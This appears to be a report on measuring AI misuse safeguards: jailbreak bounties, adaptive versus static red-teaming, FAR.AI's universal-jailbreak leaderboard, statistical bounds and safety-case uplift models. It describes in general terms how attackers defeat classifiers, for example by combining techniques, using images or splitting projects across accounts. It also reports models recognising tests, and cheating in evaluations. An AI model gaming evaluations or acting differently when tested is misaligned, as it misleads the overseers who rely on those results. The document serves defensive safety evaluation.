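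Rubrics have other weaknesses that better prompts may not fix. A topic earns a point if the answer contains any one of the listed phrases, so an answer can name the right equipment, get the quantities wrong and still pass. Every topic counts the same, even one that the process cannot work without. And because the checklist comes from a model's answers, it may reward that model's mistakes.

The grader can also fail. In a public test in February 2025, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for one question, presumably because the answers looked harmful. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader properly would have changed 0.26% of results, which could matter in a test that only four people passed. Developers can check for such errors by having experts grade a sample without seeing the grader's scores. The sample should include answers just below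 the pass mark, because reviewing only successes cannot reveal attacks that the grader missed.

### Anthropic's first tests of its classifiers

Anthropic ran three kinds of test in late 2024 and early 2025. The models involved are now several generations old, but the tests are unusually well documented.

The first was the bounty, in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the unprotected model's detail, although nine contained answers to more than six. At full detail,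 no report contained answers to more than five.

The guarded model also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which is too much for a commercial product. The bounty therefore showed only that classifiers could resist this group of attackers with a very high rate of false refusals.

Anthropic then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it automatically with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86%, with refusal training alone, to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The 86% is far higher than the 14% that got past refusal training in the sample from the bounty. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of prompts, because Anthropic had removed any generated prompt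 that failed on an unprotected model. The threshold for counting a jailbreak as successful was also lower.

In the automated test, no single way of disguising the requests got the model to answer all ten questions. In the public test that followed, Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons for a week in February 2025. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four people succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal.

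If Anthropic had ended the test on the fifth day, no participant would have fully succeeded. It had introduced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted more skilled people or persuaded others to continue. Anthropic points out that participants learned at once from its grader whether an answer was good enough, and that it left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and retrained the classifiers on what it found. The test therefore measured how long the classifiers lasted without the monitoring meant to support them.

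### Static and adaptive attacks

Anthropic's generated prompts were static attacks, fixed before the test began. Participants in the bounty and the public test made adaptive attacks, which they adjusted in response to the pipeline's behaviour. Static tests take less work and are easier to repeat, but their results can be badly misleading. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks got past most of the 12 in the large majority of cases.

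Layered pipelines have the same problem. In July 2025, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI reported that an attack built for layered defences succeeded in 71% of cases against a pipeline that had stopped every conventional attack on one dataset.

Static tests can also exaggerate progress from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI cautions in Astra's system card that it created its static prompts with attackers told to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. If the cyber tests used similar prompts, part of Astra's lead comes from attackers having practised on Sol but not on Astra.

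OpenAI reduces a related problem by taking half of its static prompts from an attacker it did not use to train Astra. It also runs adaptive attackers that respond to the model over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models against those too, which is stronger evidence that it has learned more than a list of known attacks. But all of these system-card tests leave out the production classifiers, so they are component tests of the model's refusals.

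Static attacks are still the right way to check that an old weakness stays fixed. OpenAI replays known jailbreaks on new versions, and reports that GPT-5.5's final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its outside red-teaming campaigns. That is good evidence that the repairs worked against those prompts, but it doesn't show whether the same red teamers could have bypassed the repairs with another hour of work.

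### What the UK's testers found

AISI measures safeguards partly by how long its experts take to defeat them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI says it found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. It defines these as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, and says they reliably get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable unprotected model.

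AISI's experts tried to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer biological misuse requests. They needed ten minutes to succeed with one and more than seven hours with the other, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes progress in this area to added layers of safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, and to developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

The comparison involves only two systems. Experts spent the ten minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, whereas the seven hours included inventing a new attack. If somebody published the second attack, the next person might also need only ten minutes. Expert time therefore measures the effort needed to discover an attack. Developers also have to estimate how quickly a discovery would spread and how quickly they could respond.

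Protection also varies by type of harm within a single model. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow category of biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful categories. Some classifiers cover only one subject, so a strong result in biology may be almost no evidence of protection against fraud or cyberattacks. A test report should give a separate result for each category.

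A more capable model is not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' science scores with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition and found that capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI suggests that a capable model can be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not.

In 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, which also worked in multi-turn agentic tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same attack, and another in which the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed system. In February, AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If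 attackers can build similar tools, hours of expert labour will become a less useful measure, and testers will also need to report the number of queries and the amount of computation used.

AISI may have fewer chances to run such tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that the two companies would not give the institute access to new models. AISI still published results on December 1 for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both solved its hardest simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the cyber safeguards were off, so the result indicates what an attacker could gain by defeating them, but not how hard that would be.

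### Choosing who attacks

| Attacker | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of fixed attacks | Comparing versions and checking old repairs | Developers can train against the same attacks |
| Bounty | Getting many different approaches | Participants may give up early or exploit the grading |
| Expert team | Finding new attacks on a strong pipeline | Results depend on a few people's skill and time |
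| Automated attacker | Making thousands of attempts after every change | It may miss strategies outside its repertoire |

Bounties buy many hours of testing for little money. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first one, or about $20 per estimated hour. But many short efforts are a poor substitute for a long one. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each, and the only high-risk vulnerability found in Anthropic's later production system took 30 hours to find. For an earlier cascade, experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks that the programme's participants had missed. A bounty that pays only for success also gives skilled people who expect to fail little reason to try.

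Automated attackers are becoming a practical alternative for much of this work, and developers can run them overnight on each new configuration. They need supervision because an attacking model could learn to satisfy the grader without getting anything harmful, as some of Anthropic's human participants did. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

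The choice of test should depend on what has changed. After a small adjustment to a classifier's threshold, a developer can replay known attacks and run the automated attacker again. A new model, a new kind of classifier or a new tool for an agent should be tested by experts, who can look for weaknesses that nobody has listed. A benchmark is worth running before the experts start, because their time is too expensive to spend finding attacks that are already public.

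Experts and automation also work well together. The experts who broke Anthropic's cascade used automated tools, and AISI's team writes its own. A developer that can afford only one outside test should probably hire such a team, describe the pipeline to it, and pay for its time whether or not the team succeeds. The developer should also reserve some of that time for a second attempt, after repairs, on the exact configuration it plans to release.

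## What a clean end-to-end result establishes

Suppose that on its second attempt the expert team sends 1,000 attacks through the exact configuration the developer plans to release, and every one fails. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. A pipeline that lets through one attack in 5,000 would pass the same test about 82% of the time.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that one attack succeeds, and assume that the n attacks in the test are independent and equally likely to succeed. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean result unlikely, so the tester can rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies:

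(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the borderline value is:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees 1,000 attacks all fail can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks succeed. If attackers then send 100,000 similar attacks in a year, up to about 300 successes would be consistent with the clean test. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 failed attacks in a row.

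Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about such a result: how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, and how many patients they followed and for how long. For an AI pipeline, the answer to the first question depends mostly on the grader. If the grader misses a quarter of successful attacks, 1,000 attacks with no recorded success only put the true success rate below about 0.4%.

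The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of a particular age or sex. If only 50 of the 1,000 attacks were in Swahili, the bound for attacks in Swahili is about 6%. A developer who reports only the overall bound could hide a serious weakness in one language.

### How much testing extreme reliability takes

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) examined how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

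Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than bounding it. To get within 20% of the true rate, a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it failed. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

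Finding and fixing bugs until a program is reliable enough would also take too long. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment that removed bugs from six programs one at a time, and assumed that each program would keep improving at the same pace. One of the programs would have reached the required reliability after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

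Their calculations also include an exception that matters for AI. If a system receives one input a month in normal use, but testers can try one every tenth of a second, they could finish testing in 16 days. An AI pipeline is a little like this because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and attack them overnight, so the number of trials is no longer the main obstacle.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about testing by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a program has run for time t₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t is:

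t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would require first observing a billion hours without failure.

Other evidence, such as a record of success with similar products, can help, but only if it is very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who can test a system for only 1,000 hours essentially has to believe beforehand that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure.

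They also explain why the last improvements take the most testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so engineers remove those early and spend longer and longer looking for the rest. In data from one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Red teams probably see the same pattern, since they are likely to find the easiest jailbreaks first.

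A repair also weakens the earlier evidence, because it may introduce a new fault. Attacks that failed before the repair are still relevant if the change was small, but the developer can't simply add them to the later ones and apply the rule of three.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Engineers then had to worry more about the equipment that runs the test and the "oracle" that decides whether each output is correct. The oracle for an AI pipeline is usually another language model with a rubric, so after a million automated attacks, the grader may be the largest source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier work. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers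 can collect.

### Waymo's record on injuries and deaths

Waymo has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's simplest calculation requires. Waymo reports on more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. The company publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Dividing each difference by the percentage reduction gives the approximate numbers behind it:

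| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 1,026 | 185 |
| Any airbag deployment | 82% | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 58 | 3 |

Three crashes is a small count, but the comparison is still informative because human drivers would have had many more. If the count varied only by chance, three crashes would be consistent with a long-run average of up to about nine over that distance. Even nine would be about 85% fewer than human drivers would have had, provided that the human benchmark is right.

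The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the 2024 US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record of no deaths would have shown only that Waymo's rate was below 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely better than the national average. That average also covers rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for robotaxis in cities. Waymo's own claims are about injuries and airbag deployments, and its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths but does not separate them.

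Other figures support the general finding but also show how much the results depend on what the researchers count. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Analysts caution, according to Quartz (2026), that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The record is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on an unmapped country road.

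Still, Waymo can reasonably use past miles to predict future ones on similar streets, because roadworks and heavy rain do not become more common when a car handles them badly. Past results are a less reliable guide for an AI pipeline, since attacks that work are likely to be used more often.

### Attackers choose their inputs

Suppose a pipeline blocks every attack except those that use one unusual disguise. Testers who generate attacks at random produce the disguise once in 100,000 attempts. If they run 1,000 attacks, all will almost certainly fail, and the testers will correctly report that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks succeed. But someone who discovers the disguise and uses it for every request will succeed every time, as will anyone who learns the technique from them.

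The testers' arithmetic was correct, but their bound applied only to attacks generated the same way as theirs, and the attacker began generating them differently. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software when they wrote that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. An attacker can deliberately change the environment of an AI pipeline.

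Attacks in a test are seldom independent either. A red teamer with a promising idea may try a hundred versions of it. If 1,000 attacks consist of 100 versions of each of ten ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent trials. A clean result then puts the success rate for new ideas below about 26%, not 0.3%. A test report that gives only the number of queries can therefore make the evidence seem much stronger than it is.

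### Uncertainty in Anthropic's counts

Anthropic's red teaming of its successive classifier systems found some high-risk vulnerabilities, but so few that chance could have affected the counts. Cunningham and colleagues report the number of these vulnerabilities and the number of queries for each system. The table adds a 95% confidence interval for each system's rate of vulnerabilities per query, treating queries as independent trials.

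| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The interval for the production system is the range of long-run vulnerability rates that could plausibly produce a count of one. If a test of 198,000 queries found 5.57 vulnerabilities on average, it would find one or none only 2.5% of the time. If the average were 0.025, it would find at least one only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these averages by 198,000 gives the upper and lower ends of the interval.

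The production system's measured rate is less than a third of the rate for the separate classifiers, but its interval overlaps most of theirs. Overlapping intervals do not prove that the two rates are equal. The two tests together found 14 vulnerabilities, and the production system received 22% of the queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the production system.

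The evidence for the first switch to an exchange classifier has the same problem, since a result at least that favourable would occur about 25% of the time if nothing had improved. The evidence is better for the three newer systems together, which all judge the answer along with the request. Red teamers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against them, and a result at least that favourable would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This is stronger evidence for the move to exchange classifiers than for any particular version. But these percentages understate the uncertainty, because queries from one red teamer are not independent and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through.

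More testing could settle the comparison. If red teamers had sent about 560,000 queries to the production system and still found only one vulnerability, the system's interval would no longer have overlapped that of the separate classifiers.

Hours of work may be a better unit than queries. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the same kind of red teaming would have an even chance of finding one in the next 1,736 hours, which is about one week of full-time work for 43 people. The formula would not apply to a team with different skills or better tools.

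Tests of the two-stage cascade show how much the choice of testing team can matter. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme sent it 569,000 queries and never got it to answer all eight questions with one jailbreak. If those queries had been independent trials, the rule of three would have put the rate of such jailbreaks below about one in 190,000. But the experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system.

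The programme's result still held for its participants, but it was a poor prediction for people who worked differently. A serious attacker could choose to work like the experts.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran a different kind of test, using the same fixed attacks on four flagship models from several companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The group started from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, 21 strengthen another technique, 17 change the form of the text and six are follow-up messages. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations.

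FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red teamer. It used 360 harmful requests, split equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests for dangerous information, and half stated a harmful purpose more openly.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each combination had to pass three rounds in a given domain:

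1. It had to work on at least half of 8 requests.
2. It had to work on at least half of 24 different requests.
3. It had to work on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain.

FAR.AI counted a combination that passed all three rounds in at least one domain as a universal jailbreak. The results differed greatly between companies:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
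|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

Expert help mostly made attacks stronger where random search had already found weaknesses. It did not reveal a new kind of weakness in Grok or Gemini. The red teamer had not tailored the combinations to any particular model, and doing so might have revealed more.

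The first two costs are averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to an attacker who tries each combination on 8 requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. They adjust for near-identical combinations. For Grok, this estimate is between $102 and $206 in the four domains where the search succeeded. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives an average of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, where the second method gives $206. The order of the models is the same under both methods, but the dollar amounts are clearly rough.

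The announcement also overstates one result when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok across every domain tested. The technical report counts jailbreaks that work in any one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten under expert guidance.

### How FAR.AI calculated the lower bound

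FAR.AI found no jailbreaks in Fable 5 and Sol, so it could not divide by the number found and used the rule of three instead. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about three in every 1,000 might still work. At that rate, an attacker drawing from the same pool would try about 333 combinations on average before finding one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives a lower bound on the average cost, which Timm and colleagues put at $14,200.

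They describe this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much if a universal jailbreak exists. That claim is too strong because the calculation bounds only the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three combinations in 1,000 work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 attempts, for less than a third of the average cost.

The bound also depends on how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tested 10,000 random combinations and found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times as high, though the models would have been no safer. Fable 5 and Sol have the same bound because they passed the same test, so their matching bounds are not evidence that they are equally hard to break.

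The most important limit is that FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of this version because running them against so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stall.

This gap can be large. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, with or without expert guidance, but AISI's experts had developed one for its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI's attack, so the two groups may not have tested the same configuration. Even so, a developer with only FAR.AI's result would have had little warning of what a skilled team could do.

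FAR.AI's automated graders could also have missed some jailbreaks. The group's staff labelled 600 answers by hand, and the graders had missed 23.6% of the answers that staff counted as successful attacks. If a combination worked on 85% of requests and the graders missed the same share of its successes, its measured rate would be about 65% and it would fail the final round. This probably doesn't explain the clean results for Fable 5 and Sol, because the final review of 200 answers from the earlier models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no successful attacks that the graders could have missed.

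Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discovered version of these attacks should reliably get dangerous help from a model. Failing means that other companies already use defences that would have stopped the attacks. FAR.AI's announcement rightly says that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety".

### Harm that the tests do not cover

FAR.AI chose subjects on which developers have worked hardest to prevent misuse, and reasons that a model with weak safeguards there is probably weak elsewhere too. A model that does well on these subjects may still be weak on others, since testers have jailbroken one model far faster on other harmful subjects than on a narrow category of biological misuse. FAR.AI tested the models only in plain chat, so its results do not cover agents that use tools.

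Testing each conversation separately leaves another gap. Suppose an attacker divides a harmful project into 20 innocent-looking questions and asks them from five accounts. Each answer may be harmless by itself, so every classifier could make the right decision and the tester would record no successful attacks, even though the attacker could still combine the answers.

To test for this, a developer could give a red team a whole project, several accounts and a few weeks, with the usual monitoring on. Experts would then grade the finished result and compare it with what a similar team could do without the model. This would cost far more than grading single answers. It would also miss attackers who spread their questions among several companies, since no developer can inspect all the conversations. Access to other companies' models also weakens the benefit of one company's strong safeguards,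 because an attacker who cannot break Fable 5 may get the same help from a model that costs $58 to break.

The model may also detect that it is being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that refuses more often when a request looks like a test would make the pipeline seem safer than it is. The risk is greatest for layers that depend on the model's behaviour, such as its refusals or an agent's choice of actions. A separate classifier that reads only the text is less likely to have this problem, but it could still have learned the style of familiar test questions.

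To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, developers can write two versions of each harmful request that ask for the same information, one worded like a typical benchmark question and the other like ordinary traffic. If the model refuses the first version more often, the benchmark results are probably too favourable. Equal refusal rates are weaker evidence that the results are accurate, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

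### Claims that end-to-end tests support

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If a tester can repeat it on the release configuration, the pipeline has that weakness, regardless of how other attacks fare. The tester still has to check the answer, since automated graders can mistake failures for successes and successes for failures. FAR.AI's graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, so one flagged answer among hundreds may be an error. A universal jailbreak in its test needed at least 54 successes on 72 requests, and occasional grading errors could not produce that many.

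End-to-end tests can also find faults between layers that component tests miss. If an input classifier reads only text but the model also accepts images, one test with a harmful request inside an image would reveal the gap. The developer could fix it without first estimating how common such requests are.

Comparisons between systems can be convincing when each faces the same attack effort. FAR.AI's random search succeeded with 6.3% of combinations against Grok 4.5, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 8%. For Fable 5, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. The combinations share techniques, so they are not fully independent, but the gap is large enough that this matters little. The same approach can show whether a new version has become weaker. Grok 4.5 resisted the biology attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks against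 the newer model overall.

Finally, a test can support a claim about the least effort a particular kind of attacker would need. The claim has to include who attacked, for how long, with what tools and feedback, and what counted as success. The earliest high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system took 30 hours to find. A developer could use that figure to plan how quickly its monitoring has to detect a similar attacker, but other attackers might need less time.

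## Making the safety case and keeping it valid after release

Anthropic's production system resisted attack for 30 hours in testing. Whether that is enough depends on how long real attackers would persist, how much harm they could do and how quickly the developer would respond. A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, under which the argument covers one application in one environment. If either changes, the developer has to make the argument again.

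The simplest safety case against misuse is that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the case has to depend on the model's safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of them from AISI, wrote a full argument of this kind for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

### The claims in the example

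The developer wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards, does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold. It could measure that risk in expected deaths or financial damage per year. Three claims support the conclusion:

- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, this help will not push the risk above the threshold.
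- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

Most of the test results support the second claim, which depends on several narrower ones. The test requests must represent what attackers would need. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the released product. The red team must be more skilled than the average novice, have at least the same resources, and have a strong incentive to succeed. Clymer and colleagues therefore say that red teamers should not own shares in the developer, since shareholders would gain from an early release. The model must also behave in tests as it does in use.

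Parts of this argument are out of date. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues wrote that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Models have since become better at distinguishing tests from real use. The focus on novices is also too narrow for the strongest current models. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A developer can easily hire red teamers more skilled than a novice, but may not be able to hire any who match a well-funded criminal group.

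### From red-team hours to risk

Each red teamer tries to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests, in any order. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the unprotected model's. This produces a curve for each red teamer that relates hours spent to requests answered.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarizes the example, notes that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical. One reason is that red teamers who keep losing their accounts to bans have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer therefore lets them keep their accounts, but tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their hours. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The final curve combines both teams'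 results.

The test needs a similar adjustment for retraining. The hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A novice would benefit from at most three answers a day, but a red teamer with a working jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered before the next update. In the test, the developer therefore updates the classifiers after 24 hours or three answered requests, whichever comes first.

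The next step is an "uplift model", which converts hours into risk:

annual risk = a × D × average of p(t)

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The average is over the lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk with no assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift. (As printed, the paper's formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This seems to be a misprint, since it would make the uplift negative.)

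Safeguards reduce the risk in this model by using up the attacker's time. Suppose an attacker can make use of Q answers a week from an unprotected assistant, so r answers take r/Q weeks. If the red-team results imply that evading the safeguards for r answers takes a further E(r) weeks, then:

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

The attacker has the same chance of success as before, but only after working longer. Some will give up first.

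### A small worked version

The figures in this example are invented. Attackers make ten attempts a year, and each success causes an average of $1 billion in damage. The developer will accept at most $100 million a year in added expected damage. An attacker can use ten answers in a 40-hour week.

In the main test, red teamers spend an average of five hours evading the safeguards for each useful answer, and would lose an account after every ten answers. In the ban test, getting a new account takes 30 hours, which adds three hours per answer. Evasion therefore takes eight hours per answer, or 80 hours for ten. Work that would take one week with an unprotected assistant takes three weeks with the safeguards.

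| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| 36 weeks | 10% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.26% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Expected damage per year | | $26 million | $410 million | $80 million |

With safeguards, an attacker who spends 12 weeks gets only as far as one who spends four weeks with the unprotected assistant. An attacker who gives up after four weeks has made about nine days' worth of progress, less than the two weeks that Clymer and colleagues assume any success requires. The safeguarded assistant adds $54 million a year to the expected damage, so it passes.

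Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts the five hours per answer to one. With the bans unchanged, evasion takes four hours per answer, and each week of work stretches to two weeks instead of three. If success rates rise steadily between the times in the table, the added damage is about $120 million a year, and the assistant no longer passes.

Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. For instance, it assumes the number of attempts stays fixed, but a well-publicised jailbreak might attract new attackers. They think developers can choose cautious versions of these assumptions. The dollar figures are therefore less useful than the comparison, which identifies the estimates that could reverse the decision.

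### Triggers for a response

The hypothetical developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release, with access to the same websites and black markets that attackers use. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

The month is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues check it with a simulation. They assume that a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, and calculate how the risk grows as attackers use it. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because each attempt is slow. But the month starts only when the developer identifies the problem, so in this example a developer that took ten weeks to notice the jailbreak and four more to respond would act after the risk had passed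 the threshold.

The argument works poorly for harms that require only a few answers from the model, such as an attack that needs a single working exploit. Clymer and colleagues leave these cases as an open question. They also warn that very cautious estimates could cause repeated false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

A safety case starts with the conclusion its author hopes to reach, which invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In the worked version, raising the estimate from 10 to 20 attempts a year would double the added damage to $108 million and reverse the release decision. Nobody can count future attempts, so a team that wants to release its model could choose 10 in good faith. Such bias could enter Clymer and colleagues' case in many places, because expert judgement is the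 only evidence they list for the uplift model's assumptions and parameters.

The usual remedy is to give the argument to outsiders who will try to refute it. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective over time.
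3. Gather evidence that they work, such as red-team results for single layers and for the whole pipeline.
4. Plan how to reassess them regularly.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification.

In the third step, outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's own. The institute also sees value in having them criticise the final justification. The order of the steps helps too, because a developer that writes down its requirement before testing will find it harder to relax it after a bad result.

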